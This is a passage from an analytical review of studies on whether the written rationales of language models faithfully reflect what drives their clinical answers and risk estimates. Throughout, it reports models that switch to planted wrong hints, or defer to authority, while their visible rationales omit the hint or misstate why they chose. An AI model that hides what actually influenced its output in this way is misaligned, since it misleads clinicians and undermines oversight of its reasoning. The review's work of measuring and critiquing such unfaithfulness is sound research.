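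In one example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide as the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. After the edit changed the question to chronic mountain sickness, the model still discussed the acute form in its reasoning and chose acetazolamide again.

The 72.9% figure measures how often neither the reasoning nor the answer changed after a question was edited, and Xu and colleagues take it as a sign that the two are decoupled. But keeping the same answer was usually right. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and in 98.5% of them they did not agree that the correct answer had changed. That leaves the weaker objection that the reasoning didn't mention the edit. If an edit to a question about an antibiotic changes the patient's age from 45 to 75 but the drug of choice is the same, good reasoning may not need to mention age. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule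 cannot detect a model that takes new evidence into account without restating it.

Some of the edited questions also made little sense. One clinician rated 54.8% of all the edited questions fully valid, and the other rated only 36.5% fully valid. A model that does not mention an incoherent detail may still be accurately reporting how it reached its answer.

The word-matching rule that detected mentions was crude too. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found a precision of 0.49, so only about half of the texts counted as mentioning the edit actually did. Many of the false matches came from negation, because the rule counted even an unrelated "does not" as a mention. These errors make mentions look more common than they are, so the true share of silent, unchanged cases is probably a little above 72.9%. A language model that judged the texts by meaning put it at 74.3%. The count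 therefore seems sound, but it is unclear how to interpret the silence.

The 16.6% of cases in the lower right of the table look worse for the models, because the answer changed after an edit that the reasoning never mentioned. Some of these changes probably come from general instability. Adding one irrelevant sentence, such as a remark that the patient drinks three cups of coffee a day, changed 17% to 72% of answers, depending on the model. For every model, this changed more answers than editing the patient's age or sex did.

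### When damaged reasoning leaves accuracy unchanged

Xu and colleagues' edits to the reasoning give more direct evidence of whether the text drives the answer. The edits changed accuracy by a median of about zero across the 14 models, and 11 of them stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score. The largest fall was 4.1 points.

However, Lanham and colleagues found on LogiQA that answers can change often while accuracy barely does. Cutting the reasoning short changed between 11% and 53% of answers in the seven open models for which Xu and colleagues report the figure. The text, or the act of writing it again, evidently affected which option the model chose, even if it didn't make the choice more accurate.

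Most of the other edits were mild. The number edit shifted one randomly chosen figure by at most seven, which might turn an age of 45 into 46. The insertions were remarks such as a reminder that the order of operations applies. After a cut, the model continued from where the text stopped and still had the full question, so it could rebuild whatever was missing. A model could rely heavily on its reasoning and still give the same answer after all of these edits. Lanham and colleagues inserted outright mistakes, and Cox and colleagues wrote whole arguments for the wrong answer. These are harder tests because a model that relied on its reasoning would be less likely to keep its answer. Qwen2.5-14B changed no more than 1% of its answers when a number changed or a paraphrase replaced some words, but that is little evidence of how it would respond to a false lactate value.

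Xu and colleagues also compared answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. Across nine open models, the median change with reasoning was a loss of 0.4 points in accuracy, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 10.7 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 12.1. These results are evidence that the reasoning did not help, but weak evidence that it had no effect, because accuracy cannot fall by 12 points unless the reasoning, or the prompt that asked for it, changed many answers.

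The researchers also told GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B to choose only an answer that followed from the written steps, and to revise the steps if it did not. This instruction hardly improved the models' ability to distinguish edits that mattered from edits that did not. Writing "base the probability on your reasoning" in a JSON prompt may have just as little effect.

There is less evidence on commercial models. Xu and colleagues did not store the reasoning of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, so the 72.9% figure does not cover them. These models' accuracy also stayed steady under the reasoning edits. However, all three are now old, and the open models had at most 14 billion parameters.

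### Removing the evidence that a model cites

Another approach is to delete the reasons a model gives from the question, one at a time. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) did this with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions, which are modelled on the American medical licensing exam. Each model answered with a chain of thought. The researchers then redacted one cited step from the question and asked again. This is a case edit, because the model has to write new reasoning without the redacted information, although the researchers describe it as testing whether the reasoning causes the answer.

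Redacting a reasoning step changed the answer about 10% of the time. Accuracy fell by one to five percentage points from baselines of 86% to 92%. Afolabi and colleagues report that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them, which they take as a sign that the rationales are unfaithful. That conclusion depends on their dividing harmful changes by the number of questions a model had answered correctly, and helpful changes by the number it had got wrong. ChatGPT-5 had 92 correct answers and only 8 wrong ones, so a few chance corrections produced a high rate. Because accuracy fell overall, harmful changes must have outnumbered helpful ones.

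In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) used a response format close to a JSON rationale, with named fields for the reasoning, three to five key factors, the answer and a confidence score. They gave 150 MedQA questions to six models, then removed from the question each concept the model had cited and asked again. Only 23.3% of these removals changed the answer.

This is easier to interpret as a measure of faithfulness if we know how often the answer would have changed without the edit. Bolla and colleagues also asked each question ten times with no edit. The last column below shows the share of those runs in which the answer differed from the model's usual one.

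| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed with no edit |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 17% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33% | 8% |

Removing the concepts that DeepSeek-R1 cited changed its predictions clearly more than simply rerunning the model did, but for OpenBioLLM there was almost no difference. The comparison is rough because the repeated runs used a fairly random setting and the removal test may not have.

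*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) provides another comparison, using the same six models and apparently the same 150 questions. Adding a sentence that gave the patient's race and sex changed 20.3% of answers. Some of these sentences also altered the case itself, since they could introduce a 45-year-old at the start of a newborn's case. Even so, removing a reason the model had cited changed the answer only slightly more often, at 23.3%.

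One of Bolla and colleagues' examples suggests that chance played a part. For a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini cited DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, among its key factors. The model inferred the syndrome, which is never named in their summary of the case. So there was apparently little to remove, yet the answer changed and the concept was counted as a cause.

### Why correct answers can look less faithful

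Bolla and colleagues found that the concepts a model cited had less effect on its answer when the answer was correct. The average share of cited concepts that changed the answer was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. The researchers suggest that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and then rationalise them.

Easy questions could produce the same pattern even if the model isn't rationalising. Suppose a cited finding adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of the chosen answer in each of two questions, and the model's explanation of this effect is accurate both times.

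| Question | Probability with the finding | Probability without it | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.95 | stays |
| Hard | 0.62 | 0.38 | changes |

The finding contributed equally in both questions, but a test based only on the answer letter would classify it as decorative in the easy question and causal in the hard one. Because models get more of the easy questions right, correct answers would have lower scores than incorrect ones even if every explanation were perfectly faithful.

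Bolla and colleagues' other results fit this account. Scores rose with question difficulty (a correlation of 0.408) and fell as a model's answers became more consistent across runs (−0.466). MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, though the hard group had only 23 questions. Bolla and colleagues interpret the lower scores on easy questions as greater use of shortcuts, which is also possible. Comparing correct and incorrect answers to equally difficult questions would help to distinguish the two explanations. Recording probabilities would help more, because it would show the fall from 0.98 to 0.95.

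This problem largely goes away for a risk estimate. With multiple-choice answers, a finding's effect is visible only if it changes the chosen letter, but a risk estimate can also show a small effect, such as a change from 0.32 to 0.28.

### Comparing what a model cites with what it leaves out

Testing only the cited findings leaves out half of the matter, since a rationale can also fail by omitting something influential. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compared the two. A second language model listed the concepts in each question, such as the patient's vital signs or refusal of treatment, and rewrote the question without each one in turn. Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to every version and measured how far the distribution of answers moved. The effect of removing concept c is

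effect(c) = D[p(y | x without c) ‖ p(y | x)]

They then correlated these effects with how often the model's explanations implied that each concept mattered. Explanations score well if they cite influential concepts more often than unimportant ones.

The same formula works for a risk. If removing the nursing home lowers the woman's estimate from 0.32 to 0.20, the effect is

0.20 ln(0.20/0.32) + 0.80 ln(0.80/0.68) ≈ 0.036

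and a rationale that never mentions the nursing home would lose marks in proportion to how large this is beside the effects of her other findings.

On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o scored 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.30. All three models are old, and the estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for GPT-4o and Claude run from just above zero to about 0.6, so GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three models, may have scored highest by chance.

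One question described a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insisted that she was fat and refused fluids and food, and asked how to manage her condition in the long term. Her mental state on arrival, alert and oriented, had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude never implied in its explanations that this mattered. It nearly always cited her vital signs (0.07) and her refusal of treatment (0.10) instead. A clinician reading those explanations would have misunderstood what the recommendation depended on.

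Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) extended case edits to images in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*. They altered the text or the image in questions about chest X-rays and scored six models' explanations, partly on whether they attributed the answer to its actual causes. Commercial models scored 25.0% on attribution and open ones 1.4%, although some of the open models answered just as accurately. The automated attribution scores agreed well with those of four radiologists. Edits to the text changed the explanations more than edits to the image did. The rationale from any risk tool that combines a scan with notes may therefore reflect the notes' description of the scan more than the scan itself.

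### When several findings point the same way

Matton and colleagues' method assumes that a tester can change one concept without disturbing the others, and they acknowledge that it sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. Clinical findings are usually correlated. The woman's low blood pressure, raised lactate and rising creatinine, for example, all suggest poor perfusion. A model might class her as high-risk if at least two of the three are present. Removing any one would then leave the answer unchanged, so a test that removes one at a time would show no effect for any of them, although together they determined the answer. A rationale citing all three would score zero even though it was completely faithful.

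Overlap could therefore explain much of the gap between 100% and the 10% or 23.3% that Afolabi, Bolla and their colleagues found. Removing findings in groups would address this problem.

In *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records*, Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the written reasoning drives a numeric risk estimate. Their system, Cedar, predicts outcomes such as high blood pressure or abnormal blood fats in young people with diabetes. It returns a probability and a table of the chart values it cites as evidence, each with its visit date. The researchers masked the cited values in 110 patient records, covering 3,096 citations in total.

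No single citation was decisive in Cedar's predictions. Comprehensiveness, which measures how far a prediction moves when a piece of evidence is removed, averaged 0.08 in type 2 diabetes and 0.05 in type 1. Masking the top ten citations together moved the probability by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.065 for ten values chosen at random, so testing citations only one at a time would have wrongly suggested that most of them had little effect. The cited evidence alone was also nearly enough to reproduce the original prediction.

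These are the best results so far for the faithfulness of clinical rationales that accompany a probability. They are less impressive than the fivefold difference suggests, because a chart contains many values that are irrelevant to the prediction, and random masking often hides those. Cedar also cited about 28 values per patient, so it had many chances to include the important ones. Most of the predictive information was in the recent history of the outcome itself, which is easy to cite correctly.

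They also concern the patient's record, not the written reasoning. Cedar could have based its estimate directly on a patient's weight and past results, and listed those values because they were the obvious choices. Replacing one patient's evidence table with another's, while leaving both charts unchanged, would show how much the written evidence contributes to the estimate.

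## Whether the written reasoning discloses what influenced the answer

Suppose the chart of the woman with pneumonia also contains the line "risk score last night: low", which someone pasted in from another patient's notes. If that line lowers the model's estimate from 0.32 to 0.20, her doctor needs to see that in the rationale so they can check the line and discard it. Hint tests measure how often models disclose this kind of influence.

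### Three rates from one test

The tester first asks a model each question without a hint and records the answer. The model then gets the same question with a hint that points to one option, usually a wrong one, and the tester records the new answer and the rationale. This yields three rates:

- The flip rate is the share of answers that differ from the answer without the hint.
- Adherence is the share of answers that match the hinted option.
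- The acknowledgement rate is the share of rationales that mention the hint.

None of these alone measures undisclosed influence. Adherence includes questions where the model would have chosen the hinted option anyway, and the flip rate includes changes to an option other than the hinted one. In *Lie to Me*, Young therefore counted a hint as influential only if the answer changed to the hinted option, and calculated how often the model acknowledged the hint in those cases alone.

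The rate at which rationales acknowledge a hint can depend on which answers are counted. Suppose that wrong hints on 100 questions change 36 answers to the hinted option, and that 20 of the 100 rationales mention the hint, including 9 of the 36 for changed answers. The acknowledgement rate is 20% over all rationales but 25% over the influenced answers. The other 11 rationales that mention the hint may do so only to reject it.

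### Plain hints and answer positions

Afolabi and colleagues ran a hint test on the same 100 MedQA questions they used for their redaction experiment. The models had to return JSON with two to four sentences of reasoning, followed by the answer letter. The hint was a single line after the options, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B." These are the results for wrong hints.

| Model | Accuracy, no hint | Accuracy, wrong hint | Flip rate | Adherence | Acknowledgement |
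|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 72% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 77% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 82% | 85% | 0% |

The models' compliance is not very surprising because, as Afolabi and colleagues concede, a model trained to follow instructions may treat the line as information from the user. But this justifies the answer more than the rationale. Someone who read only ChatGPT-5's JSON would see clinical reasons for B but no sign that the prompt had supplied that answer.

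Claude chose the hinted option about as often when it acknowledged the hint (41 of 51 runs) as when it did not (39 of 49). The acknowledgements would still have helped a reader, who could have discounted those 41 answers.

No model, including Claude, acknowledged a correct hint. Most of these omissions mean little, because the models already got about nine in ten of these questions right without hints. The correct hints changed 34 answers across the three models, and only those 34 rationales could have left out an influence. A few of the 34 changes may be due to chance, since Claude's accuracy on the same questions without hints was 86% in one experiment and 89% in another. Claude was open about wrong hints but not correct ones, an asymmetry similar to the one Cornish and Rogers found in DeepSeek-R1.

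The acknowledgement rates are lower bounds because Afolabi and colleagues searched for a list of phrases such as "based on the hint", which would miss a rationale that called the hint "the stated answer". However, their manual spot checks agreed with the phrase search, and missed paraphrases are unlikely to explain counts of zero in 200 rationales.

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the position of the answer could bias the models, as it had biased older models in Turpin and colleagues' experiment. They gave the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always B, then a test question with a different correct answer. The models picked B only 1% or 2% of the time, so the explanations had no position bias to disclose, and none mentioned position. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer models are more robust, or that MedQA questions are too easy for position to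 matter.

Gemini's results don't quite fit this null finding. Its accuracy was 80% when the correct answer was at B and 97% when it was elsewhere, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. A model that avoided B after seeing it three times in a row would produce that pattern. If Gemini did this, its explanations omitted an influence on its answers, though in the opposite direction to the bias the researchers were looking for.

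### Hints with a clinical source

Nobody writes "the correct answer is B" in a chart, but charts do contain colleagues' opinions, earlier conclusions and references to guidelines. Ji, Guo and colleagues, in *MedOmni-45°*, built a benchmark around hints of this sort. It has 1,804 medical multiple-choice questions and seven types of hint:

- an appeal to clinical guidelines
- a suggestion from the user
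- highlighting of one option
- a tip from a questionable source
- structured data that implies an answer
- a scoring scheme that favours an option
- a reminder of the model's supposed earlier answer

Each type of hint came in two versions that favoured different options. Each question had 15 prompts, including one without a hint. Seven models produced about 189,000 responses.

Call the answer without a hint b, the answer with a hint a, and the hinted option h, and let f equal 1 if the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The benchmark's two safety measures are then

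sycophancy = P(a = h and b ≠ h)

faithfulness = P(f = 1 | a = h and b ≠ h)

The first is the share of all hinted runs in which the model switched to the hinted option. Ji and colleagues report one minus this share, so higher is better. The second, faithfulness, is the share of those switches in which the model acknowledged the hint. The paper's printed formula for faithfulness instead gives the joint probability of switching and acknowledging, which would be zero for a model that resisted every hint. The reported scores must be conditional on switching, as a figure caption in the paper indicates, because QwQ-32B scored up to 84% for faithfulness while resisting hints better than average. Under the printed formula, it would have had to switch at least 84% of the time.

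GPT-4o switched its answer in response to hints less often than the open models did, but it acknowledged the hint in only 20% to 30% of switches. Acknowledgement was lowest for structured data and reminders of an earlier answer, averaging below 10%. The reminders rarely changed an answer, so their figure is based on few switches. Appeals to guidelines reduced resistance and acknowledgement the least. OpenAI's o4-mini-high often refused to show its reasoning, and Ji and colleagues left it out of the faithfulness results.

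They combined the two measures into a safety score and compared it with accuracy. The more accurate models tended to have lower safety scores, with a correlation of −0.53, which they call a universal trade-off. That claim is too strong for seven models whose accuracy ranged only from 78.2% to 82.8%. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.92 to 0.37, which includes zero. All seven models are also old by now.

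Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, and the open models gpt-oss-120b and R1-14B, a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They compared two kinds of misleading sentence on 8,627 questions. An evidence cue was a fabricated clinical claim in favour of a wrong option, and an answer cue only asserted that the wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after an evidence cue and 49% after an answer cue. The other two models were also misled more often by answer cues than by evidence cues.

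GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often when the answer cue was attributed to an authority, and 4 points more often when it was attributed to the patient. A consultant's mistaken opinion in the notes may therefore be far more dangerous than a patient's.

For 1,153 of the questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad also checked whether the models disclosed the cue. The open models' reasoning traces left it out in 2% to 19% of cases. The visible responses, where a JSON rationale would appear, left it out much more often, in up to 93% of cases. Young had found the same gap on general questions. It was largest in gpt-oss-120b, where keywords for the hint appeared in 93% of the reasoning traces and none of the visible answers.

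A reader is also unlikely to detect the influence in other ways. Linzmayer and Elhadad gave a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, either the trace or the visible response and asked how likely it was that something outside the clinical evidence had steered the decision. At a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, GPT-4.1-mini detected 78% of the steered decisions when given gpt-oss-120b's traces, but never more than 32% when given visible responses. Both figures depended on guidance that the researchers wrote after studying the same data, so GPT-4.1-mini would probably do worse on new cases.

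### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

All of these rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three methods to classify the reasoning from the 10,276 influenced answers in *Lie to Me*. Searching for 38 text patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. Passing the remaining cases to three language-model judges raised this to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 was asked in every case whether the answer depended on the hint, the rate was 69.7%.

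The disagreement was largest for social hints.

| What the hint claimed | Pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor believes the answer is B | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose B in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata lists B as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key gives B | 88.4% | 79.4% |

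In a typical disputed case, the model notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and writes that it also arrives at B. The text patterns count this as an acknowledgement because it mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the text presents the professor's view as incidental. For the professor hints, there were 883 cases where only the pipeline found an acknowledgement and 2 where only Claude Sonnet 4 did.

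Young regards both readings as defensible, but the stricter one seems better for a clinician. Each of these models had given a different answer when nobody mentioned a professor, so "I also arrive at B" is probably misleading about why the model chose B. Mentioning the influence still has some value. A doctor who reads "the overnight score was low, but her lactate and blood pressure also suggest low risk" at least knows to look at the pasted line.

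The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve under the pipeline and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings correlated at 0.67. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues reported an acknowledgement rate of 39% in 2025, whereas Young's two methods gave 94.8% and 74.8%, although Young's hints were also more explicit. Nobody has labelled the 10,276 cases by hand, so the classifiers can't be checked against human labels. When developers compare acknowledgement rates from different papers, the differences may come from the classifiers rather than the models.

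Some patterns in *Lie to Me* depend less on the choice of method. Under both methods, models rarely acknowledged the reminder of an earlier answer and fairly often acknowledged the stolen answer key. Young suggests that models may have learned in training to flag rule-breaking, while deferring to an expert or to their own earlier view conflicts with the expectation that they reason independently. Clinical records contain many expert views and earlier conclusions, but little improperly obtained information.

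### When silence is an omission

A rationale that doesn't mention a hint has left out a cause only if the hint changed the answer. Omitting a hint that had no effect is not evidence of unfaithfulness, because a faithful rationale only needs to include what influenced the answer. The raw omission rate counts both kinds of omission.

Linzmayer and Elhadad report how many of the silent responses had adopted the wrong option, so these can be separated from the silent responses that had not. The last column is the product of the two shares.

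| Model | Cue | Responses silent about the cue | Silent responses that chose the wrong option | Silent and wrong, of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | Answer | 73% | 88% | 64% |
| R1-14B | Evidence | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Answer | 93% | 72% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Evidence | 54% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Answer | 87% | 61% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | Evidence | 52% | 2% | 1% |

GPT-5.4 did not mention 52% of the evidence cues, but in nearly all of those responses it had not followed the cue either. When it did not mention an answer cue, it had usually chosen the wrong answer that the cue suggested. Few of those wrong answers would have occurred anyway, because the models rarely chose that option without a cue.

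The low figures for evidence cues come partly from the definition of disclosure. A response that repeats the fabricated claim as a clinical fact counts as disclosing it, even if it does not say where the claim came from. This definition is reasonable when the clinician has the chart, because they can look up a false finding stated in the rationale, whereas an undisclosed opinion leaves them nothing to check.

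Bolla and colleagues repeated questions and found that some answers change by chance, so a changed answer does not always show that a cue influenced it. If 12% of answers change when a weak cue is added and 8% would have changed without it, the cue accounts for about a third of the changes, and the reasoning for the rest omits nothing by leaving the cue out. Chance changes matter little for hints that change three-quarters of the answers, but they matter a lot for subtle edits such as the changes to age and sex that Xu and colleagues made.

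A Yes-or-No test would also not count the model's failure to mention a pasted line that lowered its estimate of the woman's risk only from 0.32 to 0.26. If the model states a probability, the tester can see such a shift and measure how closely the estimate follows the hint. For example, if the pasted line had said "risk last night: 12%" and the estimate fell from 0.32 to 0.22, the estimate would have moved halfway towards the hint.

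A chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, even when the hint clearly changed the answer. The hint may prompt the model to look for evidence for an option, and the rationale may then report the evidence that actually led to its answer. Zaman and Srivastava have argued along these lines.

Linzmayer and Elhadad have some evidence that written reasoning can affect the answer without disclosing what shaped the reasoning. They took 40 reasoning traces in which R1-14B had reached the wrong answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each trace off after every fourth sentence, attached the opening part to the same question without the cue, and sampled the answer 30 times. The chance of the wrong answer typically reached one half about a third of the way through the trace with evidence cues, and about 72% of the way through with answer cues. The partial reasoning could therefore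 lead the model to the wrong answer even without the cue. The late rise for answer cues is harder to interpret because there was no comparison with ordinary traces, in which the model may also settle on an answer near the end.

Such a rationale accurately describes the last step but omits the first, which is often the one a clinician needs to correct. A doctor who disagrees with the stated reasons can dispute them, but will not think to delete the pasted line.

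### Irrelevant details and a numeric risk

Panda, Bose and Joshi (*Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, 2026) measured how irrelevant information shifts a numerical answer rather than a letter. They invented 50 patients, each with 15 features such as diagnosis, depression score and hours of sleep, and asked four models to score each patient's risk of hospitalisation. They then added up to 50 details of little or no medical relevance, five at a time, such as a favourite colour or a liking for chocolate. With four prompt styles and five runs of each combination, this produced 44,000 responses.

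Their measure of instability is the absolute difference between a patient's mean score with the added details and the mean score without them:

Δ = |mean score with details − mean score without|

Δ grew significantly with the number of details in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt, or in 8 under the stricter threshold Panda and colleagues set to allow for multiple tests. For GPT-4o mini, the increase was significant under every prompt. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it did not meet the stricter threshold under any prompt, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, it did so only under the neutral prompt. These results are weaker than their summary, which describes a significant increase across all models and prompts.

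The first five details produced the largest single shift, which Panda and colleagues interpret as special sensitivity to the first irrelevant information. Random variation would produce the same pattern. Because Δ is an absolute difference, noise pushes it above zero even if the details have no effect. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, two averages of five runs will differ by about 0.05 on average. Δ also grows as more details are added, which is better evidence of an effect, although longer prompts might also make the scores more erratic. Some of the details, such as exercise and relationship status, may not be irrelevant, since a psychiatrist might well ask about them.

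The models also gave a weight and a reason for individual features. Unlike the rationales in the hint tests that didn't mention the hint, these explanations disclosed irrelevant details, probably because the prompts asked the models to account for the score feature by feature. One response added 0.5 for having a driving licence, which it described as a possible barrier to getting care. Another subtracted 0.5 for being bilingual, and others subtracted 0.2 for giving blood and 0.1 for picking up litter. The size and direction of the weights varied between patients.

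Panda and colleagues examined these explanations only by reading them, and say they had no way to confirm that the stated weights matched the real influences. A model that assigns a weight to every feature will mention the influential ones even if it cannot identify them. The weights are at least specific enough to test. If the JSON for the woman with pneumonia listed the nursing home as adding 0.12 to her risk, a developer could delete the nursing home from the record, run the model 25 times, and check whether the average fell from 0.32 to about 0.20.

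## What writing the reasoning first does to a risk estimate

A rationale that influences the risk estimate can also make the estimate worse, because the estimate then depends partly on text that may contain less information about the patient than the record does. The harm varies with how the developer obtains the risk estimate and whether the model has learned from examples that contain rationales.

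### Verdicts that push the risk to an extreme

Jang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-14B whether each of 3,228 intensive-care patients in the MIMIC-III database would die in hospital. The models either answered immediately or reasoned first, and the researchers took the risk from the answer token. The models' confidence (the larger of the two outcome probabilities) spread over the whole range from 0.5 to 1 when they answered immediately, but clustered near 1 when they reasoned first. After reasoning, gpt-oss-120b's lowest confidence for any patient was 0.9998, so every patient's risk was either at most 0.0002 or at least 0.9998. Jang and colleagues call this risk polarization.

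They attribute this partly to the model stating a verdict in its reasoning before it answers. The last sentence of the reasoning stated the predicted outcome in 71.7% of cases for gpt-oss-120b and 44.1% for Qwen3-14B. Suppose a model answering immediately about the woman with pneumonia gives death a log-odds of −0.8, a risk of 0.31. If it first writes "this patient is likely to die", almost no answer except Yes fits, and the log-odds might jump to 9, a risk of 0.9999. If it writes "likely to survive" instead, they might drop to −9. Her lactate and blood pressure are still in the prompt in both cases, but the answer token mostly reflects the sentence before it.

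More than a quarter of gpt-oss-120b's rationales had no closing verdict, and the scores that followed them were just as extreme, so closing verdicts can't be the whole explanation. Presumably an earlier verdict or a one-sided rationale has a similar effect.

Extreme scores can still rank patients, since 0.9999 is higher than 0.9998, and a developer could spread them out again by dividing every log-odds by a constant. But rescaling can't restore information the scores have lost. If the score reflects little besides the verdict, the patients fall into two groups, and the AUROC is the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivors that the verdict classified correctly. A verdict that was right for 70% of deaths and 75% of survivors would give an AUROC of 0.725, even if the record contained more information about who in each group was sicker.

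The prediction can also change from one run to the next. Jang and colleagues show two rationales that gpt-oss-120b wrote for the same patient. One lists mechanical ventilation, low albumin, an early rise in lactate and falling platelets, and predicts death. The other lists falling oxygen needs, normal kidney function and a lactate that stayed below 2, and predicts survival. Both are coherent, and a doctor who saw only one would not suspect that the model could also predict the opposite outcome.

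Adding one sentence that told the models to weigh the evidence for survival and for death before deciding helped a little. Each patient's risk estimate was the share of ten runs that predicted death. For gpt-oss-120b, ECE fell from 0.236 to 0.205 and AUPRC rose from 0.288 to 0.303, while AUROC barely changed. For Qwen3-14B, ECE fell only from 0.583 to 0.575, which is still very poor for a database in which about 13% of patients died.

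### Arguing for both outcomes

Jang and colleagues propose a remedy, also called TRIAGE, in which the model writes a separate rationale for each outcome. For the woman with pneumonia, the rationale for survival might be that she is breathing without a ventilator, and the rationale for death would be her blood pressure, lactate and creatinine. A heading for the final decision follows, and then a single token, 0 or 1, with no summary or verdict in between. Software computes the risk from the logits of those two tokens, once with the rationales in each order, and averages the two results.

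A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, learned the format in two stages. Larger models wrote the training rationales. For each patient and each outcome, they had to assume that the outcome would happen and list only the findings that supported it, or leave the space blank if there were none. The small model learned to reproduce both lists, followed by what had really happened. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded it for separating patients. For a patient who died, the reward was

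R = −average over survivors of [m − (σ − σ′)]₊²

where σ is the log-odds of death from this response, σ′ is a survivor's mean log-odds, m is a margin set to 1, and the subscript plus turns negative values into zero. If the patient who died has log-odds of −0.8 and a survivor has −1.0, the gap is 0.2, which falls 0.8 short of the margin and costs 0.64. A survivor at −2.0 would cost nothing. A further term trained the final token directly on the outcome.

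Four of the five benchmarks concerned death in hospital, and the fifth concerned sepsis within six hours. The mean AUPRC was 0.574. GRU-D, the best of the specialised neural networks, which give no written reasons, scored 0.555, and TimeCAP, the best earlier method built on a language model, scored 0.491. The mean AUROC was 0.873, nearly the same as the best specialised network's 0.870. The mean ECE was 0.038, compared with 0.219 for TimeCAP.

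A comparison on one of the mortality datasets, known as P12, isolates the effect of the rationales.

| Training | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.864 | 0.534 |
| Rationale for the true outcome, then outcome (average of ten runs) | 0.838 | 0.431 |
| Rationales for both outcomes, then outcome | 0.869 | 0.564 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.873 | 0.590 |

One-sided rationales clearly hurt performance, even after averaging ten runs. Rationales for both outcomes seem to have helped, but the AUPRC gain of 0.030 over training on outcomes alone is not large relative to the standard deviation of about 0.02 across the five data splits.

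Calibration improved almost entirely in the second stage, when the mean ECE fell from 0.180 to 0.038. Part of this improvement is probably unrelated to reasoning. In the first stage, half the patients in each training batch had the outcome, although only 4% to 18% of patients in the datasets did. Training on such a mix makes a model overestimate risk. At P12's event rate, it would give a patient with a true risk of 0.14 an estimate of 0.5. The second stage largely restored the real proportions.

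Jang and colleagues also ran a case edit on 1,000 patients. When they erased the measurements that the model had cited for its predicted outcome, its new predictions agreed with the old ones less than expected by chance. Erasing the same number of random values changed little. So the cited measurements affect the prediction, but a case edit can't show whether the rationales themselves do.

GPT-5.1's rationales were rated slightly higher than TRIAGE's, but its predictions were worse. Two clinicians rated rationales for 30 patients on a five-point scale. GPT-5.1, which had not been trained on the task, averaged 4.68, and TRIAGE averaged 4.48. One of the two clinicians accounted for all of that difference. On the same dataset, GPT-5.1's AUPRC was 0.493, compared with 0.590 for TRIAGE.

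### When the model writes out the number

Risk polarization was found in answer-token probabilities, whereas a JSON probability field contains a number the model writes. A verdict such as "overall the risk is moderate" may narrow the choice of number but leaves room for a graded estimate.

For some time researchers had good reason to prefer the probability of the answer token to the one the model writes out. In 2024 tests by Gu and colleagues, the token probability's advantage was larger for small models and for datasets in which one answer was rare. Four of the five datasets were exam questions, and the fifth had questions about details such as marital status and smoking in 200 patients' notes, so the probabilities measured confidence in an answer rather than a patient's future risk. Both kinds of probability were mostly near the extremes, even for wrong answers and without any chain of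 thought, so reasoning is not the only source of overconfidence.

Newer models still favour a few round values. When gpt-oss-120b stated risks for the MIMIC-III patients without reasoning, 37% of patients got the same value and 75% got one of seven values, whereas risks read from the answer token took 1,375 different values. With reasoning, the stated number becomes the better choice. Jang and colleagues compared it with the share of repeated runs that predicted death, which had a higher AUPRC only with about 30 or more runs per patient. They therefore used stated probabilities for every model they tested without training.

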